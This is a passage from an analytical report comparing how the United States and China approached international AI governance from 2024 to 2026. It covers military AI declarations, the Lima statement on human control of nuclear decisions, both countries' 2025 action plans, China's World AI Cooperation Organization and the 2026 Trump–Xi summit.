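The non-binding declaration relies on the judgment of trained people, as Directive 3000.09 does, and contains no general rule that weapons must stay under human control.

REAIM's second summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, revived the demand for human control over nuclear weapons. Its "Blueprint for Action" asked states to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the weapons' use, according to the excerpt in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China attended the summit but declined to endorse the blueprint. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

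| Text | United States | China | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 countries |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | Drafted and endorsed | Did not endorse | 54 countries by 2024 |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | 61 of the 96 countries present |

China accepted the vaguest of the three. When 45 countries joined the Political Declaration in November 2023, analysts told Wang, of the South China Morning Post, that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. This is plausible, but the declaration's rule on deactivating weapons can't have been the main obstacle, because China had been asking since 2021 for a stricter rule that humans be able to suspend any weapon at any time. Beijing probably found it harder to accept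 that the US had drafted the declaration and that it included a promise to publish information about military systems. China was also not isolated in Seoul, where about a third of the governments present did not endorse the blueprint either.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. The two governments' separate accounts of the meeting overlap on AI more than their accounts of Woodside or Geneva did. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

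| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Both leaders affirmed the need to address AI risks, improve safety and cooperation, and promote "AI for good for all" | Both affirmed the need for more cooperation and "AI for good for all"; nothing on risks or safety |
| Nuclear weapons | Both "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use them | Both "stressed the need" for the same |
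| Military AI | Both stressed developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned |
| Technology restrictions | The US will keep stopping the use of its advanced technology against its security | "Small yard, high fences" is not what a major country should do |

The English wording on nuclear weapons is identical after the verb: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese text in Han and Yang's Xinhua report matches it closely: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It uses 人类 (humankind) and 控制, the ordinary word for control, rather than the flexible term 可控 from Chinese industrial policy or the 受控于人 that Xi used in 2026.

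Neither government's nuclear clause mentions AI. The clause is connected to AI by its place among the AI items, and Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI".

It is odd that the Chinese readout leaves out the sentence on military AI, because "prudent and responsible" is China's own phrase from the 2023 initiative. Beijing can't have objected to the idea. It may not have wanted to present the idea as an agreement with Washington, or its officials may have just written a shorter summary. The American readout used "AI for good for all", a phrase from the Chinese-led UN resolution.

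The two governments agreed on the nuclear sentence 21 months after the first American draft of the Political Declaration and a year after the Woodside summit. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," Sullivan told reporters, leaving them to "fill in the gaps" about whether China had changed its position. China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

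One thing that had changed was the wording. The American draft of 2023 covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. That leaves out a good deal:

- **Early warning.** Software may interpret satellite and radar data and report that missiles are on the way.
- **Decision support.** A system may recommend a response, or choose which options a leader sees.
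- **Execution.** Nothing is agreed about the systems that carry out an order after a person has given it.
- **Verification.** There are no inspections, no exchange of information, and no definition of "human control" against which anyone could measure a command system.

Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack, a second system recommends immediate retaliation, and a president with six minutes to decide gives the order. Both governments would have complied with the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision. Under the broader wording, one could at least have asked whether people controlled what the president was told.

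Observers mostly treated the statement as real progress. The public radio station WUTC (2024) reported that China had never said this before, and GZERO Media called it a "big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, considered it the only notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's. The statement also filled part of a gap that Depp had identified in March, when he urged Washington to pursue the lost clause among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and France had already made the broader commitment together. After Lima, Russia was the only one of the five that had joined neither statement, and Depp had described it as a champion of nuclear systems that "blur the line of human control".

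There is also a good case that neither side gave anything up by making the statement. Human control was already American policy under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and China's 2021 paper on military AI had called for human control of weapon systems in general. Leaders are unlikely to want a machine to take the decision to use nuclear weapons from them, especially in a military as centralised as China's. Sullivan said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He defended the statement on the grounds that "you need to start somewhere".

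Both views can be right. The sentence did very little to restrain weapons, since it is hard to name anything that either military had to stop doing. It mattered more as diplomacy, because China had been unwilling to say this alongside the United States and then did, in nearly the same words as the American text. Beijing's earlier reluctance suggests that it saw some downside to making the statement, although that reluctance may have had more to do with nuclear talks in general than with AI.

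The Lima agreement would be a first step only if others followed. VOV's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reported at the time that it was unclear whether any talks would follow. Biden had two months left in office, and when a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

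## January 2025 to April 2026: Washington rejects global AI governance and Beijing proposes an organisation for it

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and dropped the Biden administration's approach to AI within days. By September, his officials had told the UN that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether. China instead proposed a new international organisation for AI, and Xi gave his strongest warning yet about the technology's risks.

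### An order on dominance and a refusal in Paris

Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023, had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title, a phrase his diplomats also put into the 2024 UN resolution. Trump revoked Biden's order, and on 23 January 2025 he signed a much shorter replacement. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), US policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It required officials to identify agency actions under Biden's order that obstructed this policy, to suspend, revise or rescind them, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

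The order creates no duties for AI companies and doesn't mention accidents, misuse or loss of control. The only fault in AI systems that Trump raised was political. He wanted them "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Much Chinese regulation also concerns what models tell people, but Chinese censors require the kind of political steering that Trump objected to.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists his four priorities: American AI as the world's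 gold standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias, and growth that helps workers.

Vance argued that a new industrial revolution would never arrive "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary", according to *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA. He did not deny that AI carries risks. He also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI, according to *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025), and called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", according to Deseret News (2025).

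The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, as did Britain. China signed it, along with 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The United States had used the last three adjectives itself a year earlier.

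The statement was not binding, so the US avoided no obligations by refusing to sign it. But the refusal gave other governments reason to think that the new administration might not sign even general statements about AI ethics. The state-run China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the American absence gave Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance".

### Xi's warning to the Politburo

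On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired the Politburo's second study session on AI. He said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He repeated his 2018 formula about safe, reliable and controllable AI. This time he also called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, and for faster work on laws and ethical standards. He wanted countries to form global frameworks, standards and norms "at an early date".

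The specialists whose comments DigiChina collected in *Forum*, by Webster, Loke and others, disagreed about how much of this was new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, noted that the country's leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and found a whole paragraph on safety unusual for a document at this level. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns to date.

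Helen Toner was struck by how little the party's message had changed, given how much the technology had. The published account doesn't mention language models, AI agents or superintelligence, and the professor who lectured to the Politburo specialised in computer vision, an older branch of AI. The call for early warning wasn't new, since the State Council had asked for such a mechanism in 2017.

These readings are compatible. Xi rated the danger higher than before but, as Wagner and Zhou also pointed out, did not say what it was. His warning was therefore as open to interpretation as the word "controllable".

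In the same remarks, Xi urged the party to "win superiority" in AI, so he was not asking for restraint. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute argued in the forum that Chinese policymakers seem to tacitly support artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work), provided that it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Xi's ambition was therefore fairly close to Trump's, although Trump's order has no equivalent of the paragraph on risk.

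### The two plans of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered. Three days later the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The American plan is a work programme for federal agencies, and most of its recommendations name the agency in charge. The Chinese plan consists of thirteen appeals to "all parties" around the world, without making anyone in particular responsible for carrying them out.

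The White House's official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The table compares the plan's full text, from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

| Issue | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Win the race, and build an alliance of countries that use American AI | Share AI as an "international public good", with particular help for developing countries |
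| Risks named | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; backdoors in foreign models; unpredictable behaviour in military use | Misuse, weak data protection, bias and energy use; nothing on weapons or loss of control |
| Who sets rules | Federal agencies, with as few rules as possible | States and international standards bodies, together with industry |
| Open models | Encourage them; the developer decides whether to release | Encourage them, with safety guidelines for open-source communities |
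| Role of the UN | One of several bodies in which to argue for the American approach | The "main channel" |
| Means of enforcement | Export controls, and conditions on federal funding and contracts | None |

The White House was much more specific than China about frontier models. It expected the most powerful systems to pose new national security risks "in the near future", and wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test for these risks "in partnership with" the companies that build the models. It reasoned that, because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are likely to appear later in its adversaries' models. CAISI would also examine Chinese models for backdoors and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

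The American plan also covers control in the researchers' sense. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a programme under the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. The White House wanted this because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, but researchers worried about losing control of AI would ask for much the same programme.

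China's plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles but leaves out the demand in Xi's 2023 initiative that AI always remain under human control. It calls for risk assessments, testing, shared information and an emergency response to "AI safety risks and threats", but gives no example of a threat. China may have kept the text vague so that as many countries as possible would support it. But when Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, he said that AI must remain a tool that humans harness and control, however the technology changes, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

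According to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), Li also called the supply of chips and computing power a bottleneck and warned that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would limit AI to a few countries and companies. The plan itself calls only for fewer "technology barriers" and, as Just Security observed, does not mention the United States or any other country.

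The two governments came closest to agreeing on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify, but they had competing reasons. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had shown in January that it could match leading American systems with less powerful chips, and Li now promised to share China's advances, particularly with developing countries. The White House saw "geostrategic value" in having the world build on open models "founded on American values". Open release is hard to reconcile with human control, because a company that can switch off a model on its own servers can't recall the copies others have downloaded. Neither plan's passage on open models addresses this.

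The White House plan called for compulsion in export controls and biosecurity, but its tests of frontier models depended on the developers' cooperation. It proposed checking the physical location of advanced chips to make sure they had not reached "countries of concern", and considering tariffs against allies that sold China what American companies could not. It would have required any institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and it called for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticised the plan for treating other countries largely as customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

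### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also used his Shanghai speech to propose an international organisation for AI. He argued that governance of the technology was fragmented and that countries needed a framework they could all recognise, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu gave the details that afternoon. As Ma (2025) explained in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would have three goals:

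- to promote practical cooperation on AI, as "a platform connecting supply with demand"
- to help developing countries build up their own abilities in AI
- to coordinate countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and so "gradually form" a global governance framework

China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. Ma invited every country that was "sincere and willing" to help prepare the organisation, and promised that it would respect sovereignty and complement the UN's work. He did not mention inspections, safety tests or binding decisions. The proposal gave the organisation no way to check whether a member's AI systems were under human control, or to act if they were not.

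The first goal is largely about trade, and the American government had a similar offer. On 5 August 2025, ten days after Li's speech, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed Asia-Pacific ministers in South Korea. His *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025) presented the United States as the "global partner of choice" for AI. Under the July plan, the Commerce Department was to assemble export packages of American chips, models and standards for countries that join "America's AI alliance". Both governments thus wanted other countries to adopt their technology and standards together, but China proposed to pursue this partly through an organisation in which other countries would be members.

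China's proposal for WAICO is also partly at odds with its support for the UN. Xi's 2023 initiative had placed talks on an international AI institution within the UN, whereas WAICO would be a separate body, proposed by China and probably based there, that would help set technical standards. China can fairly reply that nobody has to join and that the UN would remain the main channel. But the design would not reassure an American official who already feared Chinese influence over standards.

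Aletihad's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) reports that Xi first spoke about the proposal on 1 November 2025, at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea, and that he thought the organisation could set governance rules. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025) describes a more modest role for WAICO, which would provide "public goods on AI". It says Xi wants AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", but does not mention human control of AI. Trump was not there to respond because he had flown home after his own meeting with Xi, where they agreed to roll back some trade and technology controls for a year. China signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*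 (2026).

### The dispute at the UN

The July plan called for the United States to use its position in international bodies, rather than leave them, to argue "vigorously" for a different approach. The White House complained that too many efforts at the UN, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere had favoured burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A commentator for Tech Policy Press judged that regulation annoyed the administration more than Chinese influence did.

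In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that governments had outlined a year earlier in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the technology's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states, and the UN scheduled its first full meeting for Geneva in mid-2026. Neither body can make rules. China had already backed both in its July plan.

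Kratsios responded for the United States at a Security Council debate on 24 September, saying it would "totally reject" all attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He said a flourishing future lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not in "bureaucratic management", according to NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025). The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted a change in the American tone. Many other countries stressed "meaningful human control" in the same debate.

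Kratsios also dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This is consistent with the July plan, because a government can worry about models that help terrorists make a pathogen and still think talk of extinction is exaggerated. But it removes the main reason to want worldwide rules for the most powerful systems.

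The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". The 1972 treaty bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Trump also called AI potentially "one of the great things ever" and said that it could be dangerous.

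The two speeches conflict less than they seem to. Trump proposed using AI to help check whether countries obey an existing treaty, while Kratsios rejected international control over AI itself. The American delegation made both points in October in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), saying that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements" but that efforts to control it through the UN were "counterproductive". The distinction would be hard to maintain in practice. Trump gave no details, but other governments would be unlikely to trust an AI system to check compliance without examining how it worked and agreeing on when to accept its findings. Those arrangements would be a limited form of international AI governance.

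Ma Zhaoxu spoke for China immediately after Kratsios. He wanted an "open, inclusive, fair and nondiscriminatory" environment for technology, opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", and supported a central role for the UN. He responded to the American objection to global governance by raising China's objection to export controls, much as China's delegation had done in Geneva.

The complaint about bureaucracy was the weakest of the three American arguments when applied to these particular bodies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called it a "misrepresentation" and told NBC News that regulation would stay with sovereign states. Washington could answer that voluntary standards sometimes become mandatory, and that a standard can keep a company out of a market as effectively as a law can. This is a reasonable concern about an organisation that coordinates standards,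 as WAICO would, but it applies much less to a panel of scientists.

The argument about censorship is stronger. A government could cite the clauses on local law and public opinion in China's 2023 initiative to act against a chatbot that criticised it. Ma's reply, as NBC News reported it, did not address this. The Trump administration also had preferences about content. Its July plan would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, and would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective". A developer that declined would lose the federal government as a customer, but Chinese developers are legally required to follow the censorship rules.

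The American worry about Chinese influence is understandable, but a government that stays away from a forum leaves more of it to its rivals. Toner had predicted in April that China would make more of international engagement as the United States retreated from leadership. Axios (2025) warned that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond. Renan Araujo, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, told NBC News that nobody wants a burdensome bureaucracy and that the United States had succeeded in building small coalitions, though he expected AI's problems to cross borders more often as the technology advanced.

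Both governments claimed to be defending national sovereignty. Kratsios cited it in opposing the UN's plans, while China made respect for it a principle of its own plan and of WAICO. Neither government offered to let an outside body inspect its AI companies, so they disagreed about whether governments should work out common rules at the UN, but hardly at all about whether anyone should enforce them.

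### Signing some texts and refusing others

Although the United States had "totally" rejected global AI governance, it still endorsed some international texts on AI. APEC (2025) announced that its 21 members, including the United States and China, had approved a joint declaration in Gyeongju that recognised the rapid advance of AI. They also adopted a separate initiative on AI. Both were economic documents from a consultative forum, and neither created a supervisory body.

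The administration was less willing than its predecessor to endorse international declarations on military AI. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration at the third REAIM summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in early February 2026. China had also declined at the Seoul summit, but for the United States this was a reversal. American officials still claimed to lead on the subject, though by a standard the US wrote for itself. They had described it as "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" in their October statement to the UN.

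Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi. On 20 February he again rejected global governance of AI and argued that the technology could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China. Both this declaration and the statement that Vance had refused in Paris a year earlier were voluntary, so the different decisions more likely reflect the summits' subjects. The Indian hosts had built their summit around spreading the benefits of AI, which was close to the "opportunity" that Vance had wanted to discuss in Paris.

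## May to August 2026: The Beijing summit and Xi's speech in Shanghai

The United States rejected global AI governance but did not rule out talks with China alone. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would discuss AI, which they had not done officially since the Geneva meeting two years earlier. In July Xi gave a long public speech on AI, and China and 28 other countries founded the organisation that Li Qiang had proposed.

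### What the two governments agreed in Beijing

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 17 May, covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft. It also announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, where the two governments will discuss economic disputes, but it doesn't mention AI.

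American officials did talk about AI in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the summit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Trump said on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Fudan University's analysis *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects these remarks alongside the Chinese government's account. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said in response to questions that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

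Even the Chinese confirmation came late. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, summarizes Wang Yi's 15 May press briefing and includes no item on AI. Both governments seem to have treated AI as a secondary result of the summit. Bessent had already announced the agreement on television, so the American omission doesn't show that Washington denied it. But the omission left the administration without a written commitment of its own.

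The two accounts also differ on the purpose of the talks. The foreign ministry wanted the two countries to promote the development and governance of AI for the benefit of humanity. Bessent's protocol was aimed at criminals and terrorists who might get hold of powerful models. It would restrain neither government and did not address loss of control. The Fudan University researchers saw this approach as a way to avoid the two countries' military and intelligence rivalry by focusing on a shared threat. They also quoted Bessent's plan to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". China insists on each country's right to govern AI in its own way, so it was unlikely to accept that as the purpose of the talks.

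### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

The fact sheet did include one phrase that mattered to Beijing, calling for the two countries to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, by The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, treats this as Xi's new phrase and the White House's use of it as a sign that the administration was accepting his framing. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, noted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, though, that the US government had already adopted "strategic stability" in February; China added the word "constructive".

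In arms control, strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. The Chinese phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu wrote that Washington hoped it would make competition calm enough to produce purchases and other visible results, while Beijing hoped it would lead the United States to stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition and to respect China's "core interests", above all Taiwan.

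The White House also qualified the phrase with "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Harding read this to mean that the United States would support stability only while it served American interests. He thought the Chinese version was also conditional, because China expected both sides to "honor our words" and keep their policies steady.

This ambiguity affects AI mainly through computer chips. Before the summit, the United States had largely stopped adding new tariffs, export controls and company blacklistings against China, and The Asia Group found it unclear whether the administration had now in effect promised to continue that freeze. An American official could see a new chip restriction as normal competition within a stable relationship, while a Chinese official could call it a breach. The new boards would probably not settle such a dispute. The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive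 goods", which Liu took to exclude advanced semiconductors and AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* was more hopeful, calling it "notable and promising" that both sides had agreed to the phrase at all.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July. He had not attended in person since the event began in 2018, according to Sylvia Ma's *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026). Shortly before the speech, Trump had used a televised address to accuse China of the "largest compromise of election data in history". Xi did not reply to the accusation. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), mentions the United States only as the place where young scholars first proposed the concept of AI, in 1956.

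Xi began with four questions for humanity. The official translation of the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese wording is closer to a prediction: when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them? This is how *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, renders it. Xi's other questions concerned safety when algorithms take part in decisions, ethics, and the widening gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. He then made four "observations":

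1. Countries should be open and let innovation drive growth. Xi encouraged open-source AI, and wanted both old and new industries to use the technology.
2. They should strengthen their awareness of risk and "ensure that AI is secure and controllable".
3. AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. Its values should reflect "humanity's common values".
4. Countries should show solidarity and improve global governance, with help for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

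Xi discussed human control in his second observation, where he said that "AI should be a trusted tool for humanity". He asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This was more specific than his sentence at the White House two months later, because he named some means of control. However, these are all measures a government would run, and none is a property of the AI system itself, such as the ability to halt it. Xi also set no capability threshold above which stricter rules would apply.

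In the next sentence, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". China uses such language against American export controls, so the safety demand came with a trade complaint, as it had in the 2023 initiative. Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a Xinhua summary, includes both human control and the complaint about national security but leaves out the monitoring and early-warning systems. The Korean service of China's state radio, however, mentioned only Xi's call for human control in its headline.

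The warning about injustice came in the fourth observation. Xi wanted countries to help the Global South build up its abilities in AI and so "prevent creating new historical injustice". He did not explain the comparison. He had opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he presumably had in mind the countries that gained late or little from earlier industrial revolutions. He offered some practical help over the next five years:

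- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars
- centres for applying AI, developed with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather

Xi also asked countries to coordinate their "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" and to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Kratsios had "totally" rejected this at the UN ten months earlier. Xi gave no example of a rule or standard. He spoke of the "important role" of the UN, whereas China's 2025 plan had called the UN the "main channel". The change may only be a speechwriter's choice, but it suited Xi, who was announcing a new organisation outside the UN.

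Some foreign coverage made Xi's words sound stronger than they were in the official text. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, reported that Xi had said no single country should dominate the industry. In the official text, he said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

### What was new in the speech

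Most of the speech repeated earlier texts, sometimes with a different audience.

| Line in the speech | Where it had appeared before | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be "secure and controllable" | State Council plan of 2017; Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2018 | Very little |
| AI "always under human control" | Ethical norms of 2021; initiative of 2023 | Xi asked countries to ensure it, where the initiative had asked developers |
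| AI as a tool for people | Li Qiang's Shanghai speech of 2025 | Xi added "trusted" |
| Early warning and emergency response | Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 | Xi now recommended them to all countries |
| Coordinated strategies, rules and standards | Ma Zhaoxu's description of WAICO in 2025 | The president now asked for this himself |
| Measures to "forestall loss of control" | No earlier public remark by Xi about AI | New |

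The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group that includes China and Russia, have also called for coordinated strategies, rules and standards, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

The new line came near the end, where Xi urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, said she knew of no earlier time Xi had spoken of losing control (失控) of AI specifically, though he had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. 失控 is less ambiguous than 可控 ("controllable"), because it most naturally describes a system that has stopped doing what people want.

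Arcesati did not think the speech showed that China's leaders shared the worry of AI safety researchers abroad that a capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) was one hint that they might, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model's design. But the day before the speech, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that pointed to a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power. Someone who let a perfectly obedient chatbot make all their decisions would have lost control in this sense.

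Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thought the change was more one of emphasis. Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of a speech, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also spoken about it at length a few days earlier at a national science conference.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish WAICO and became its founding members. The organization's seat is in Shanghai. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators said China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. These are probably the other 28 WAICO signatories, not countries that made separate deals with China.

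Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By early August, WAICO had 37 members. The full list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

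The organisation will have a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC lists three priorities. Two of them, building up members' abilities in AI and matching suppliers with customers, come from Ma Zhaoxu's 2025 outline, and the third is supporting the UN. The agreement's broader aims include safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as promoting "global governance" of the technology. Neither SESEC nor the ministry mentions inspections, mandatory tests or penalties, which the 2025 proposal also lacked.

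WAICO was also slow to begin work. Its leadership was still unsettled after the signing. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, but did so only on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the body, which Xi had announced in July, had 38 founding members and that China was still working to bring it into full operation.

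Observers disagreed about WAICO's relationship to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, called WAICO a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Guterres, however, attended the signing and described the organisation as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Both descriptions are accurate, because WAICO is legally independent of the UN but its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC warned that most members have little AI technology of their own, so they may adopt Chinese standards whatever the agreement says about respecting sovereignty.

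### Why Washington wanted to talk

Bessent said before the summit that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Some former American officials gave a different reason. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

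This is an argument for gathering intelligence, and it would justify talks even if they never produced an agreement. It also gives Chinese negotiators a good reason to say little. In DigiChina's forum on the summit, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argued that the two countries needed crisis channels and joint work on defending critical infrastructure, a case that depends on both sides being open. His main evidence was Mythos, a model by the American company Anthropic whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in both capitals since April.

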